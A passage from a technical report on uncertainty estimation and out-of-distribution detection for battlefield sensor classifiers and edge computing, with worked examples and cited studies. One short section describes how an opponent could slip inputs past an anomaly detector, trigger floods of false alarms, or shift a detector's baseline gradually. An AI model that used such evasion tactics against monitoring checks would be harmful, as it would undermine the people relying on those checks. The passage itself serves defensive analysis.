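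The 2018 workshop recommended combining Bayesian methods with generative adversarial networks to spot anomalies. A generative model learns what whole inputs look like, so one way to use it is to flag any input it rates as improbable. Later that year, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2018) showed that this approach can fail completely.

"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" tested a generative model called Glow, trained on photographs of ten kinds of object, on photographs of house numbers. Results were in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher probability density. New photographs of the familiar objects scored 3.464 and the house numbers scored 2.389, so the model assigned a higher density to the unfamiliar images. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. A model trained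 on pictures of clothing likewise assigned a higher density to handwritten digits (1.833) than to new pictures of clothing (2.958). Two other types of generative model behaved in the same way. The effect can run in one direction only, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher density to the objects.

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect partly to the averages and variances of the data. To see how this can happen, consider a simpler model in which each of an image's 3,072 pixel values independently follows a bell curve centred on mid-grey. The most likely image is plain grey, but the model would almost never generate one, because nearly every image it generates has thousands of pixel values above or below the average. A detector based on this model would rate a plain grey picture from a covered camera as more normal than any real scene.

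*The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) reports a distribution mismatch in the house-number data set. The mismatch is a reason to use that data set carefully, but it cannot explain the result with clothing and digits.

Researchers have proposed several fixes. One corrects for an image's simplicity, measured by how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Another, the likelihood ratio, compares the model's density with that of a second model trained on altered images, which cancels out whatever makes all smooth images likely. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested such fixes on images of house numbers at different brightnesses, using a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. With blurred images for the second model, the likelihood ratio scored 0.995 on very dark images, 0.947 at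 normal brightness and 0.312 on very bright ones. In a different method, a network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar images. It scored between 0.944 and 0.993 with one kind of altered image, but averaged only 0.200, well below chance, with random alterations. These fixes work well when the engineer chooses the right alteration, which is hard without knowing what the unfamiliar images will be.

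Nalisnick and colleagues left generative adversarial networks out of their comparison because there was no settled way to calculate the probability such a network assigns to an image. This makes the workshop's proposal to combine these networks with Bayesian averaging, which Glaz and colleagues listed under "low-hanging fruit", look optimistic. The network that tells real data from imitations is a poor substitute for the missing probability, because it has learned only to recognise its partner's imitations and can't be relied on to flag an unfamiliar real object such as a tractor. Bayesian averaging could show where several such networks disagree, but it would not supply the probability either.

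*GEPC* (2026) applies a more recent generative detector to radar images of the sea. The detector uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, without further training it on radar images. It treats patches of empty water as familiar and patches containing a ship as unfamiliar, so the unfamiliar object is what the operator wants to find.

### New classes and new conditions

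An input can be unfamiliar because it belongs to a new class, such as a tractor (semantic shift), or because a known class appears in new conditions, such as a truck on wet gravel (covariate shift). The classifier must be wrong about the tractor, because "tractor" is not on its list, but it may well be right about the truck. A nearest-neighbour detector does not separate the two cases, because both recordings could be at the same distance, such as 0.55.

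Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) write in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* that most detection methods and benchmarks concern new classes. Some researchers argue that only new classes should matter, since a good classifier ought to cope with new conditions. Rainey and colleagues reply that such classifiers don't seem to exist yet, since research on coping with new conditions continues. The poor results under simulated cloud in the previous section support this view.

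### Fifty networks and three kinds of radar image

Rainey, a Navy scientist who had attended the 2018 workshop, and colleagues from the Navy, the Air Force and industry tested whether a model is more likely to be wrong on inputs unlike its training data. They used synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed image from echoes collected as the antenna moves. Their main data set pairs measured images of ten classes of military vehicle with careful simulations of the same scenes.

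The researchers trained 50 networks of one design, each from a different random start, on 806 simulated images. They added very heavy random noise to the images during training. Without this noise, the networks averaged 11% to 26% accuracy per class on a set of measured images, compared with 73% to 92% at the best noise level. They chose that level using some of the measured images that appear in the later test, so the accuracy on measured images is probably slightly too high.

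They then applied the nearest-neighbour detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% and *k* = 1. It flagged between 1.3% and 1.6% of simulated images with the training noise, all 7,200 photographs of small objects and all 7,200 images of pure noise. The results for images between these extremes were less clear-cut. The table covers the four networks that the researchers examined closely, which they chose to span a range of accuracy. Each cell gives the share of images flagged, followed by the share classified correctly.

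| Network | Simulated, without noise | Measured | Measured from a higher angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66.2% / 98.4% | 30.2% / 69.0% | 87.7% / 26.3% |
| B | 92.0% / 91.0% | 30.3% / 79.9% | 88.6% / 67.5% |
| C | 48.3% / 99.1% | 15.8% / 81.1% | 81.6% / 44.7% |
| D | 90.6% / 93.5% | 32.1% / 87.2% | 95.6% / 80.7% |

With network B, the detector flagged 1,238 of the 1,345 plain simulated images, and the network classified 1,135 of the flagged images (91.7%) correctly. It was less accurate on the images the detector did not flag (83.2%). All four networks were less accurate on the measured images than on the plain simulated ones, yet the detector flagged far fewer of the measured images. This is probably because the measured images have busier backgrounds, which resemble the noisy training images, while the plain simulated images are unusual only in being clean.

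For the higher angle, the detector flagged the most images with network D, which was also the most accurate of the four. Across all 50 networks, however, accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the share of images accepted (0.02), and at least one of the other 46 networks was more accurate than D on these images. The test had only 114 images from two classes.

The alarms were somewhat informative on ordinary measured images, where all four networks were less accurate on flagged images than on the rest. Network D classified 77.8% of flagged images correctly, compared with 91.7% of the others. The detector flagged 96 of that network's 172 errors, but also 336 of its correct answers. Across the 50 networks, accuracy tended to be somewhat higher when the detector accepted more measured images (correlation 0.36). The researchers conclude that the detector is not a good proxy for whether a network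 can do its task. They tried only one network design, though they mention similar results with another measure of unfamiliarity.

Unfamiliarity and error depend on different aspects of the features. Suppose a network has two features, one that separates trucks from cars and another that reflects background noise. A truck in an unusually quiet place may be far from the training data along the noise feature but still clearly on the truck side of the boundary, so the detector flags a correct answer. A car with a damaged exhaust may land among the trucks, close to many training examples, so the detector accepts a wrong answer.

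### SAIL-ON: scoring detection and recovery separately

In 2019, DARPA announced its programme on the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), which called for systems that notice and cope with changes in their world. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) describes novelty in the programme as a violation of the assumptions in a system's model of the world. Testers could introduce novelty at eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. The teams later graded each level as easy, medium or hard, according to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023).

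*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes a program that plays Monopoly. Evaluators could add a new class of property or action, change rents or mortgage rates, or move properties around the board, and they hid the details from the team that built the program. Detection accuracy was the share of trials in which the program detected the change without an earlier false alarm. This measure is demanding because a program with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each game, playing 50 games before the change, could not score above about 61%. The recovery score was the program's win rate after the change divided by a baseline program's win rate before it, so a program that won 45% of games would score 0.75 if the baseline had won 60%.

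*NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical reasoning tasks, also counts how many changed tasks the program goes through before it reports the novelty, with one being the best possible count. To score recovery, it tracks success over the tasks that follow, so programs that adapt quickly score higher. *NovelGym* (2024) measures the immediate drop in success separately from the time needed to adapt and the final success rate. Under its measures, a program whose success rate falls from 80% to 30% and then climbs back to 75% has suffered a large impact but recovered well.

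*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) applied the programme's ideas to a simulated mission. A program scores 1 if it detects and characterises the novelty and completes the mission, 0.5 if it understands the novelty only well enough to justify aborting, and 0 if it fails its task with friendly casualties or runs out of time. A program therefore scores higher on average by continuing than by aborting whenever its chance of success is above 50%. A commander who would rather abort than accept a one-in-three chance of casualties would need a higher score for aborting. The scheme also gives no score for completing the mission without noticing anything new. Network B's correct answers on flagged images suggest that this can happen, because a system can succeed in unfamiliar conditions without recognising them.

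SAIL-ON's most transferable finding is that a system can detect a change promptly and still recover badly, so a single score for "handling novelty" doesn't show users how well it does each. The win rates are much harder to transfer, because a changed rent in Monopoly and a new vehicle on a road may both count as novel objects or attributes without being equally difficult. Researchers therefore also sought a measure of complexity that works across domains.

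### When detection can be learned at all

More training data usually makes a classifier better. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether the same holds for detectors, and extended their answer in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection learnable if some training method *A*, given *n* familiar examples *S*, satisfies

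$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h} R_D(h)\big] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0,$$

for every situation *D* that the engineer wants to allow for. Here *R*_D is the average loss from errors, and the term with "inf" is the lowest loss that any available detector *h* could achieve. So the method must approach the best possible detector as the familiar data grow, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

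Learning the best possible detector from familiar inputs alone is provably impossible in general when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose decoys sound exactly like trucks and produce 10% of truck-like sounds in one situation and 90% in another. The best policy is to answer "truck" in the first situation and to flag everything in the second, with an error rate of 10% either way. But the training data contain only real trucks and are identical in both situations, so the method must produce the same detector for both. Whatever that detector does, its error rate is at least 50% in one of them, however many truck recordings it was trained on.

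Even when the two kinds of input do not overlap, detection may not be learnable. For one standard type of neural network, Fang and colleagues found that detection is learnable in all non-overlapping cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital recordings is finite, but too large for that to help in practice. Detection is learnable for images that differ clearly from the training data in both content and style, which fits the detector's perfect record on photographs of small objects in the radar study. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

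*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches somewhat more hopeful conclusions. It confirms that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even with no limit set beforehand on the number of examples. But detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than some fixed distance *τ* from the familiar region, or if there is no overlap and the probability density of one of the two groups varies smoothly enough.

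Their method for the fixed distance accepts an input only if the examples guarantee that it is familiar. Any input within *τ* of a familiar example must itself be familiar, so the method accepts those inputs and flags the rest. This is a nearest-neighbour detector with *k* = 1 and a threshold of *τ*, and it raises fewer false alarms as the examples fill the familiar region.

Filling that region can take an enormous number of examples. A region ten times *τ* across takes roughly ten examples to cover with one feature, 100 with two and 1,000 with three, and real networks have hundreds of features. Real data usually occupy a much thinner region, which is probably one reason detectors work as well as they do. The engineer also has to know *τ*, but can't measure the distance to a vehicle that hasn't been recorded.

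### Inputs made to look familiar

A detector flags inputs that look unlike the training data, so an opponent can try to evade it by making inputs look more like that data. Published detection rates for unfamiliar images mostly come from tests on images that nobody designed to deceive a detector. An opponent can also try many versions of a deception and use the best. If each version had an independent 10% chance of passing unnoticed, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of 20 would pass.

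Opponents can also cause alarms deliberately. A stream of strange but harmless inputs might lead soldiers to ignore the detector, or make it refer more cases to people than they can review. If engineers routinely add recent recordings to the stored examples so that the detector adjusts to changes in the weather, an opponent can also introduce a change gradually until the detector treats it as normal.

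Checks that compare data over time and between sensors are harder to defeat than a check on one recording. The workshop's proposal to model how a system normally evolves is a step towards such checks, and Glaz and colleagues also suggested using physical models to detect anomalies. If two nodes stand 500 metres apart beside the northern road, a truck travelling at 36 km/h passes the second 50 seconds after the first, and its sound and ground vibration rise and fall together at each node. A single buried device that shakes the ground like a truck would not produce that sequence, although several devices working together might.

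Checks for unfamiliar inputs don't help when the recordings are genuine. If an opponent drives one truck up and down the northern road all night to suggest a busy supply route, every recording matches the training data and the classifier correctly labels each one "truck", but a planner may then count 40 trucks instead of one.

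## Uncertainty added by computing at the tactical edge

A classifier that passed every test on a large computer may do worse on an edge node in the field. The node may run a smaller copy of the network, finish too late, work from old readings or do its arithmetic in a different order. *Understanding Uncertainty of Edge Computing* (Seo, Choi et al., 2020) defines computation uncertainty as the variance of a computation's result. Each cause needs its own measurement, because the model's confidence reflects only some of them.

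| Effect | How to measure it | Does the model's own confidence reflect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Run the original and the compressed model on the same labelled inputs | Partly, and the confidence itself can change |
| Missed deadlines | Time the whole system when it is hot and fully loaded, and count late answers | No |
| Old or missing data | Record the age of each reading and the gaps between messages | Only if the model takes the age into account |
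| Different arithmetic | Run the same inputs on every type of machine and compare the outputs | No, though nearly tied scores show which answers are at risk |

### Compressed models

The most common kind of compression is quantization, which stores a network's numbers less precisely. Engineers usually replace 32-bit floating-point numbers with 8-bit integers, which have 256 possible values and take a quarter of the memory. The rounding shifts the network's raw scores. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) proves that the top answer stays the same if every score shifts by less than half the gap between the top two scores.

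In the earlier example, the raw scores were 2 for "truck", 1 for "bus" and 0 for "car". If rounding lowers "truck" to 1.6 and raises "bus" to 1.4, the answer is still "truck", but its probability falls from 67% to 49%. A test that counted only right and wrong answers would not show this drop.

Compressed models disagree with their originals more often in bad conditions. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) compared an image classifier with its compressed copy on clean images and under 15 kinds of severe distortion. Distortion greatly reduced the gap between the top scores but left the rounding error from compression about the same, so that error could more easily change the classifier's answer. An engineer who compares the two versions only on clean images will therefore underestimate how often they disagree in rain or dust.

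In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) found that compressed 8-bit versions of two standard image classifiers disagreed with the originals on 8.0% and 6.8% of 500 images. On a much smaller network, compression changed the answers for 27 of 1,000 images. The original network's average confidence was 42% on those 27 images and 83% overall, and setting aside every answer with confidence below 50% removed all the disagreements. But that threshold used the original network's confidence, which a node running only the compressed copy doesn't have. The paper doesn't report the same check for the two larger networks.

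Compression can also do much more harm than changing a few answers. In *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, Karjol and Hanna (2026) trained networks to find vehicles, pedestrians and other objects in driving images. One of the small networks learned by distillation, which means it was trained partly to imitate the large network's outputs. In the table, the detection score is a standard measure from 0 to 1, and precision is the share of reported objects that were actually present.

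| Network | Detection score, 32-bit | Detection score, 8-bit | Precision, 32-bit | Precision, 8-bit | Images per second, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.595 | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.546 | 196 |
| Small, ordinary training | 0.533 | 0.502 | 0.633 | 0.653 | 497 |
| Small, distilled | 0.532 | 0.502 | 0.716 | 0.748 | 464 |

Compression took the large network from the best of the three to the worst. Rounding reduced the performance of the distilled and ordinary small networks by almost the same amount, although Karjol and Hanna credit distillation with making the small network resistant to it. Distillation did lower the rate of false alarms, but only with one of the two training settings they tried. After compression, the distilled network found 42% of real objects, down from 48%, so some of its gain in precision may come from reporting fewer objects. Karjol and Hanna describe the improvement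 as better calibration but did not measure calibration error. They timed the networks on a desktop graphics card.

Researchers have found that compression improves calibration in some models and worsens it in others. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) tested models that match images with text. Models pretrained on carefully selected data were often better calibrated after compression, apparently because rounding noise reduced their overconfidence. Models pretrained on noisier web data tended to get worse, and compressing the part that reads text raised calibration error by 98%. Engineers therefore have to measure calibration again after compression. If rounding has changed how the model ranks its doubtful answers, refitting the temperature cannot restore that ranking.

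### Missed deadlines

Suppose each member of a five-member ensemble takes 40 ms to run, and the system must answer within 100 ms. Running all five in sequence would take 200 ms, so only two can finish in time.

In the earlier example, five networks gave "truck" probabilities of 90%, 90%, 80%, 30% and 10%, which average 60%. If only the first two run, the system reports 90% and no disagreement. Of the ten possible pairs, three agree on "truck" with at least 80% each, one agrees that it is probably something else, and only six reveal the disagreement. If heat slows the processor until each network takes 55 ms, only one finishes and the system cannot measure disagreement. Engineers can reduce the problem by calibrating the one-, two- and five-network versions separately and reporting how many networks ran with each answer.

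Average running time is a poor guide to how often answers arrive late. The newest Raspberry Pi in Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's tests reached 88 to 91°C under sustained work, and its running times varied. Late answers also tend to cluster. A column of vehicles triggers many classifications at once, so the node is most likely to fall behind when the planner most needs its reports. An accuracy figure based only on answers that arrived in time leaves out the late ones.

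The consequences depend on what the program does when time runs out. Eurasia Review's *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a hypothetical case in which two allied machines must each check a sensor track before recommending its release. One gets the result in time. The other is busier, reaches its time limit and follows its fallback rule, which might be to wait or, if badly designed, to treat the track as checked. The article reports no actual failure of this kind.

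### Old and missing data

Suppose headquarters tracks the convoy's lead truck by radio. When a report arrives, the error in the truck's position has a variance of 100 square metres (a standard deviation of 10 metres). Each second without a report adds 25 square metres to the variance. After 20 seconds, the variance is 100 + 25 × 20 = 600 square metres, and the standard deviation is about 24.5 metres.

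This calculation assumes that the errors in the truck's estimated speed are unrelated from one second to the next. If the truck instead holds a steady speed, and the estimate of that speed has a standard deviation of 5 metres per second, the variance after *t* seconds is 100 + 25*t*². Both assumptions give a variance of 125 after one second. After 20 seconds, the steady-speed assumption gives a standard deviation of about 100 metres, four times as large as under the first assumption.

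Tracking programs often use a Kalman filter, which predicts the next position, increases its variance to allow for movement, and corrects both when a measurement arrives. Its uncertainty estimate therefore grows during a gap in communications, but the estimate is only as accurate as the motion model and the time stamps. If a report arrives 20 seconds late and the computer stamps it with the time of arrival, the filter will give an error of 10 metres for a position that is 20 seconds old. An image classifier has no such mechanism, so it gives an old photograph of an empty road the same confidence as a new one.

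Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, asked how many lost messages a filter can tolerate. Their work, which DARPA funded, covers unstable systems, where an uncorrected error multiplies at every step. An example might be the tilt of a drone that falls over without constant correction. If the error grows by a factor *a* per step, a lost message changes the variance *P* to

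$$a^2P + q,$$

where *q* is the variance added by new disturbances. Let *λ* be the probability that a message arrives. The chance of losing *k* messages in a row is (1 − *λ*)ᵏ, while the variance after those losses has grown by a factor of about *a*²ᵏ. The average stays bounded only if the chance shrinks faster than the variance grows, which requires

$$(1-\lambda)\,a^2 < 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \lambda > 1 - \frac{1}{a^2}.$$

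With a growth factor of *a* = 1.25, more than 36% of messages must arrive for the error to stay bounded. In a simulation with this factor, the error grew dramatically when 30% of messages arrived but not when 40% did. Even a bounded error can be large. With the noise levels in the example, the expected variance is at least 16 when 40% of messages arrive, compared with about 3.2 when all of them do.

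For systems with several interacting variables, the formula gives only a lower limit on the arrival rate needed. The truck's position in the first calculation has *a* = 1, so the threshold is zero and any positive arrival rate keeps the average error bounded. But the error at a given moment can still be too large for a commander who needs to know where the truck is now. *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network* (Shi, Epstein and Murray, 2010) proposes a more practical measure, the probability that the filter's error variance stays within a chosen limit.

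Sinopoli and colleagues also assume that each message is lost independently of the others, which is a poor description of jamming. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations: Tail Distribution and Critical Value* extends the analysis to losses that come in bursts. Suppose reports on the truck are due every second, each one that arrives restores the variance to 100, and the commander can accept a standard deviation of 15 metres, which is exceeded once six reports in a row are missing. If each report independently has a 36% chance of arriving, the error is over the limit about 7% of the time. If a jammer instead lets everything through for 36 seconds and then blocks everything for 64, the error is over the limit 59% of the time, even though the average arrival rate is the same.

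### The same model on different machines

Computers round floating-point numbers after each operation, so their order can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A network adds up millions of numbers, and different chips and software add them in different orders.

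In the best-known demonstration, reported in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers gave a large language model the same request 1,000 times without changing the hardware. The model was set to always choose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), yet it produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so the count of 80 measures variation rather than error.

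The answers differed because the number of requests the server was handling at once varied. Inference software groups requests, and the size of the group affects the order in which numbers are added. When the researchers kept that order constant, all 1,000 answers matched, but the change slowed a separate test on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42. A server that several units share at a forward base could have this problem, but a roadside node that classifies one recording at a time with fixed software would not.

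The same model can give different results on different machines, though the measured differences are often tiny. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) ran one language model repeatedly on seven types of graphics processor. The model's internal results were identical across runs on each type and across products with the same architecture, but they differed between architectures. In *Energy-efficient operation of neural operators for virtual sensing* (2026), a model of a heat exchanger gave different predictions on a workstation and on a Jetson, a small computer for robots and vehicles. The largest difference was 0.0000057 on the model's internal scale. The two machines also ran different software versions, so the chip may not have been the only cause.

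In Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's tests, software affected a network's outputs more than the chip did. Their small 32-bit network gave identical outputs on four Raspberry Pi computers with three processor designs. Switching the software library on one of them changed the exact output for all 1,000 images but none of the labels. The 8-bit version gave identical outputs everywhere, because integer additions give the same total in any order. Order does matter on some older PC processors, because they cap intermediate sums at 32,767. In another trial, the software accepted a request for the faster library and then silently used the ordinary one. Engineers should therefore record what actually ran as well as what they requested.

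Such differences matter only when the leading answers are nearly tied, as *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) points out for medical images. For the convoy, they would usually be harmless even in a near tie. The better route changes at a blockage probability of one in six. Two computers with estimates just either side of that figure could recommend different roads, but both roads would have almost the same expected delay. A language model that writes its own instructions is less predictable, because one different word early on can lead to a different action later.

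### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Running five networks for every prediction uses energy as well as time. If a processor draws 10 watts and each network takes 40 ms, five networks use 2 joules per prediction. A node that classifies sound every two seconds would use about 24 watt-hours a day with all five networks and 4.8 with one.

The simplest way to distil an ensemble into one network is to train the new network to reproduce the ensemble's average. For the vehicle above, it would learn to output 60%, and the disagreement between the members would be lost. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, train the network to reproduce the range as well, which for the vehicle runs from 10% to 90%. They report that it detected unfamiliar images as well as or better than several existing methods, with much less computation than an ensemble.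 However, the range depends only on the two most extreme members, so one badly trained member can widen it for every input. The new network must also extrapolate how far the ensemble would have disagreed about inputs that neither has met.

Other designs build the ensemble into a single network. BatchEnsemble shares most of its weights among the members and gives each member its own small adjustments. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* found that it behaved much like one ordinary network in accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs. BatchEnsemble mainly saves memory. In a comparison in *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), it took four times the computation of a single network, the same as a full ensemble, and Monte Carlo dropout took ten times.

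A cheaper source of information is the recent past. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *TCUQ*, designed a monitor for microcontrollers, which are tiny processors with as little as tens of kilobytes of working memory. It works as follows:

1. Run the network once on the new input.
2. Compare its probabilities, features and label with those from one, two and four steps earlier.
3. Combine the amount of change with the network's lack of confidence to get a single score, using weights fitted beforehand on labelled examples.
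4. Withhold the answer if the score is among the highest recent ones, up to a set share of all answers, such as 15%.

On three data sets, the monitor had a 0.88, 0.92 and 0.87 chance of scoring a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one, compared with 0.85, 0.91 and 0.86 for a deep ensemble. It therefore roughly matched the ensemble while using far fewer computing resources. The size of the speedup is unclear, because Lamaakal and colleagues report in one place that the monitor was 31% to 38% faster than the ensemble on the larger of two chips, and in another that it was 22% faster. On the smaller chip, the image-classifying ensemble did not fit in memory. They also measured energy per prediction and report savings consistent with those in time and size. A higher-capacity version of the monitor had a calibration error of 0.026 on images, worse than the ensemble's 0.015.

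The device gets no feedback on which answers were right, so its adjustable threshold can control how many answers it withholds but not how many of the rest are wrong. If a week of rain makes every recording harder, the threshold rises with the scores, and the device starts to accept answers that it would have withheld in dry weather. A decoy that produces the same misleading signal for several minutes would also make wrong answers appear reliable, because they would be consistent.

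Early exits are extra outputs partway through a network. They save time because the network stops at the first output that is confident enough. If 70% of recordings stop after 10 ms and the others take the full 40 ms, the average is 19 ms. Deadlines must still allow for the worst case of 40 ms, and an overconfident early output will stop the network too soon. Engineers can also average all the outputs as a makeshift ensemble, but this needs extra memory, and it too failed to fit on Lamaakal and colleagues' smaller chip when classifying images.

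A node can also send only its uncertain cases to a larger computer. Suppose it misclassifies 80 of 400 vehicles a day, and the 80 recordings it is least sure of include 50 of those errors. If the larger computer gets 90% of the 80 right, total errors fall from 80 to 38. This reduction depends on the node being less sure of its wrong answers than its right ones, and the simulated cloud tests described earlier showed how that pattern can fail in bad conditions. The node also needs a radio link to the larger computer. If jamming cuts it, the node should report those 80 cases as unresolved, because otherwise the planner can't tell its least reliable guesses from the rest.

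Seo and colleagues suggest a way for a device to choose among several larger servers. The device pastes pictures of known objects onto its own local background, sends them to each server, and picks the server whose model gets the most right. This tests the models in local conditions without anyone labeling new data. A test with 20 pictures is still imprecise, since a model that gets 16 right could easily have a true accuracy of 65% or 90%.

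### Adapting models in the field

Seo and colleagues also tried preparing a small model in advance for each condition. They trained a full-sized detector on 737 pictures of drones, and small ones on 50 pictures each. On pictures with strong sunlight, the full model scored 70%, a general small model 25%, and a small model trained on artificial sun glare 80%. At night the full model scored 90% and a small night model 95%. Each condition had only 20 test pictures, so the specialised models beat the full one by about two pictures in sunlight and one at night. The gap between the two small models in sunlight, about 11 pictures, is much more convincing. The method works only for conditions that someone expected and prepared a model for.

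*Adaptability of Computer Vision at the Tactical Edge*, the 2023 paper from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, proposes retraining vision models near the fighting. It observes that most systems there do not measure uncertainty at all. Its procedure uses prediction intervals to decide what to retrain:

1. Soldiers collect and label images from their own surroundings.
2. They compare the deployed model *f*(*x*) with the correct values. One extra network, *u*(*x*), learns how far the truth lies above the predictions, and another, *l*(*x*), learns how far it lies below.
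3. A search finds the multipliers *α* and *β* that make the interval

$$[\,f(x) - \beta\, l(x),\; f(x) + \alpha\, u(x)\,]$$

contain the chosen share of the correct values. For 90% of 100 images, five values should lie above the interval and five below.

4. Where the intervals are wide, for example for a newly camouflaged tank, soldiers collect more images of that object, retrain the model and put it back into use.

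This concept paper has no experiments of its own, and the evidence it cites for the interval method comes from river flow predictions. River flow is a number, so "above" and "below" have a clear meaning, and the method would also apply to estimating a vehicle's distance or size. It is less clear how the method would apply to a choice between "tank" and "truck".

The proposal also depends on soldiers labelling images correctly under fire or soon afterwards. If they label an inflatable decoy as a tank, retraining will make the model more confident that decoys are tanks. Retraining on a few dozen new images may also make the model worse at recognising everything else. Seo and colleagues recommend training a copy and keeping the old model in use until the new one has passed a check. That check needs labelled images that weren't used in the retraining, so a unit that trains on all 60 of its pictures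 of the new tank has none left to test whether the model improved.

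## Combining the uncertainties of the parts

A planner who has an uncertainty figure for every part of the convoy's system still needs one for the final recommendation. Multiplying the parts' figures seems the obvious way to get it. Suppose a sensor detects 95% of passing vehicles, the classifier gets 90% of vehicle types right, and the terrain model is correct for 90% of road stretches. The product is about 77%.

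That figure isn't the chance that the recommended route is the better one. The classifier's 90% probably comes from tests on good recordings, so it may not apply when the sensor barely picks up a vehicle. The recommendation can also be right when one of the parts is wrong. If the classifier labels a truck as a bus, the planner still has evidence that the road bears heavy vehicles. Multiplying also assumes that the parts fail independently, but heavy rain can drown out the sensor, confuse the classifier and soften the road at the same time. Engineers call a single condition that makes several components fail together a common cause.

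Dependence can make the true figure higher or lower. If all three parts have to work, failures that happen together affect fewer occasions in total, so the chance that all three are right could be as high as 90%. If one part backs up another, the backup doesn't help when both fail together, and multiplying their chances of failure can greatly underestimate how often that happens.

### Two cameras in dust

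Suppose the lead truck has two cameras that look for obstacles, and the truck hits an obstacle only if both cameras miss it. Dust is present 10% of the time. Once we know whether dust is present, a miss by one camera doesn't change the chance that the other misses.

| Air | Share of the time | One camera misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Dusty | 10% | 41% | 16.81% |
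| Overall | 100% | 5% | 1.69% |

The overall figures are averages weighted by how often each kind of weather occurs:

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.41 = 0.05, \qquad 0.9 \times 0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.41^2 = 0.0169.$$

A team that tested only in clear air would predict a joint miss rate of 0.01%, but the true rate is 169 times that. A team that measured each camera in all weathers, found that each missed 5% of obstacles, and multiplied the two rates would predict 0.25%, but the true rate is nearly seven times that. The second mistake is easier to make because both measurements are correct. The error is in multiplying them, which ignores the fact that a miss by one camera makes it more likely that the air is dusty. If one camera has just missed an obstacle, there is an 82% chance that the air is dusty, so the other camera's chance of missing the same obstacle is 34% rather than 5%.

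Dust accounts for 99.5% of the joint misses, so improving the cameras' performance in clear air would barely reduce them. Adding a third identical camera would cut the joint miss rate to 0.69%. Replacing one of the two cameras with a radar that misses 5% of obstacles in any weather would cut it to 0.25%, so two different sensors would do better here than three of the same kind.

Testers can measure the joint miss rate directly by recording both cameras on the same obstacles. With 1,000 obstacles in representative weather, they should expect about 17 joint misses, compared with two or three if the cameras' misses were independent. Choosing representative weather is harder, because trucks raise dust for the vehicles behind them and weather records may therefore understate how often the cameras must work in dust. If dust were present half the time, the joint miss rate would be 8.4%.

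When nobody knows how the failures are related, the Fréchet bounds give the possible range. If the cameras miss obstacles with probabilities *p* and *q*, then

$$\max(0,\; p+q-1) \;\le\; P(\text{both miss}) \;\le\; \min(p,q).$$

If each camera misses 5% of obstacles, the joint rate can be anywhere from 0 to 5%. It is zero if the cameras never miss the same obstacle, and 5% if they always miss the same ones, so that the second camera adds nothing. Knowing the miss rates in each kind of weather does not narrow the range in this example, because the 1.69% also holds only if nothing but weather links the cameras. Other things can link them too. For example, a net that hides an obstacle from one camera will probably hide it from the other. If the engineer is sure that a miss by one camera never makes a miss by the other less likely, the lower limit rises to 0.25%, but the upper limit stays at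 5%.

### Models in sequence

The law of total variance, which separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty earlier, also applies when the output *X* of one model is the input to another that predicts *Y*:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_X\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]\big) + \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big].$$

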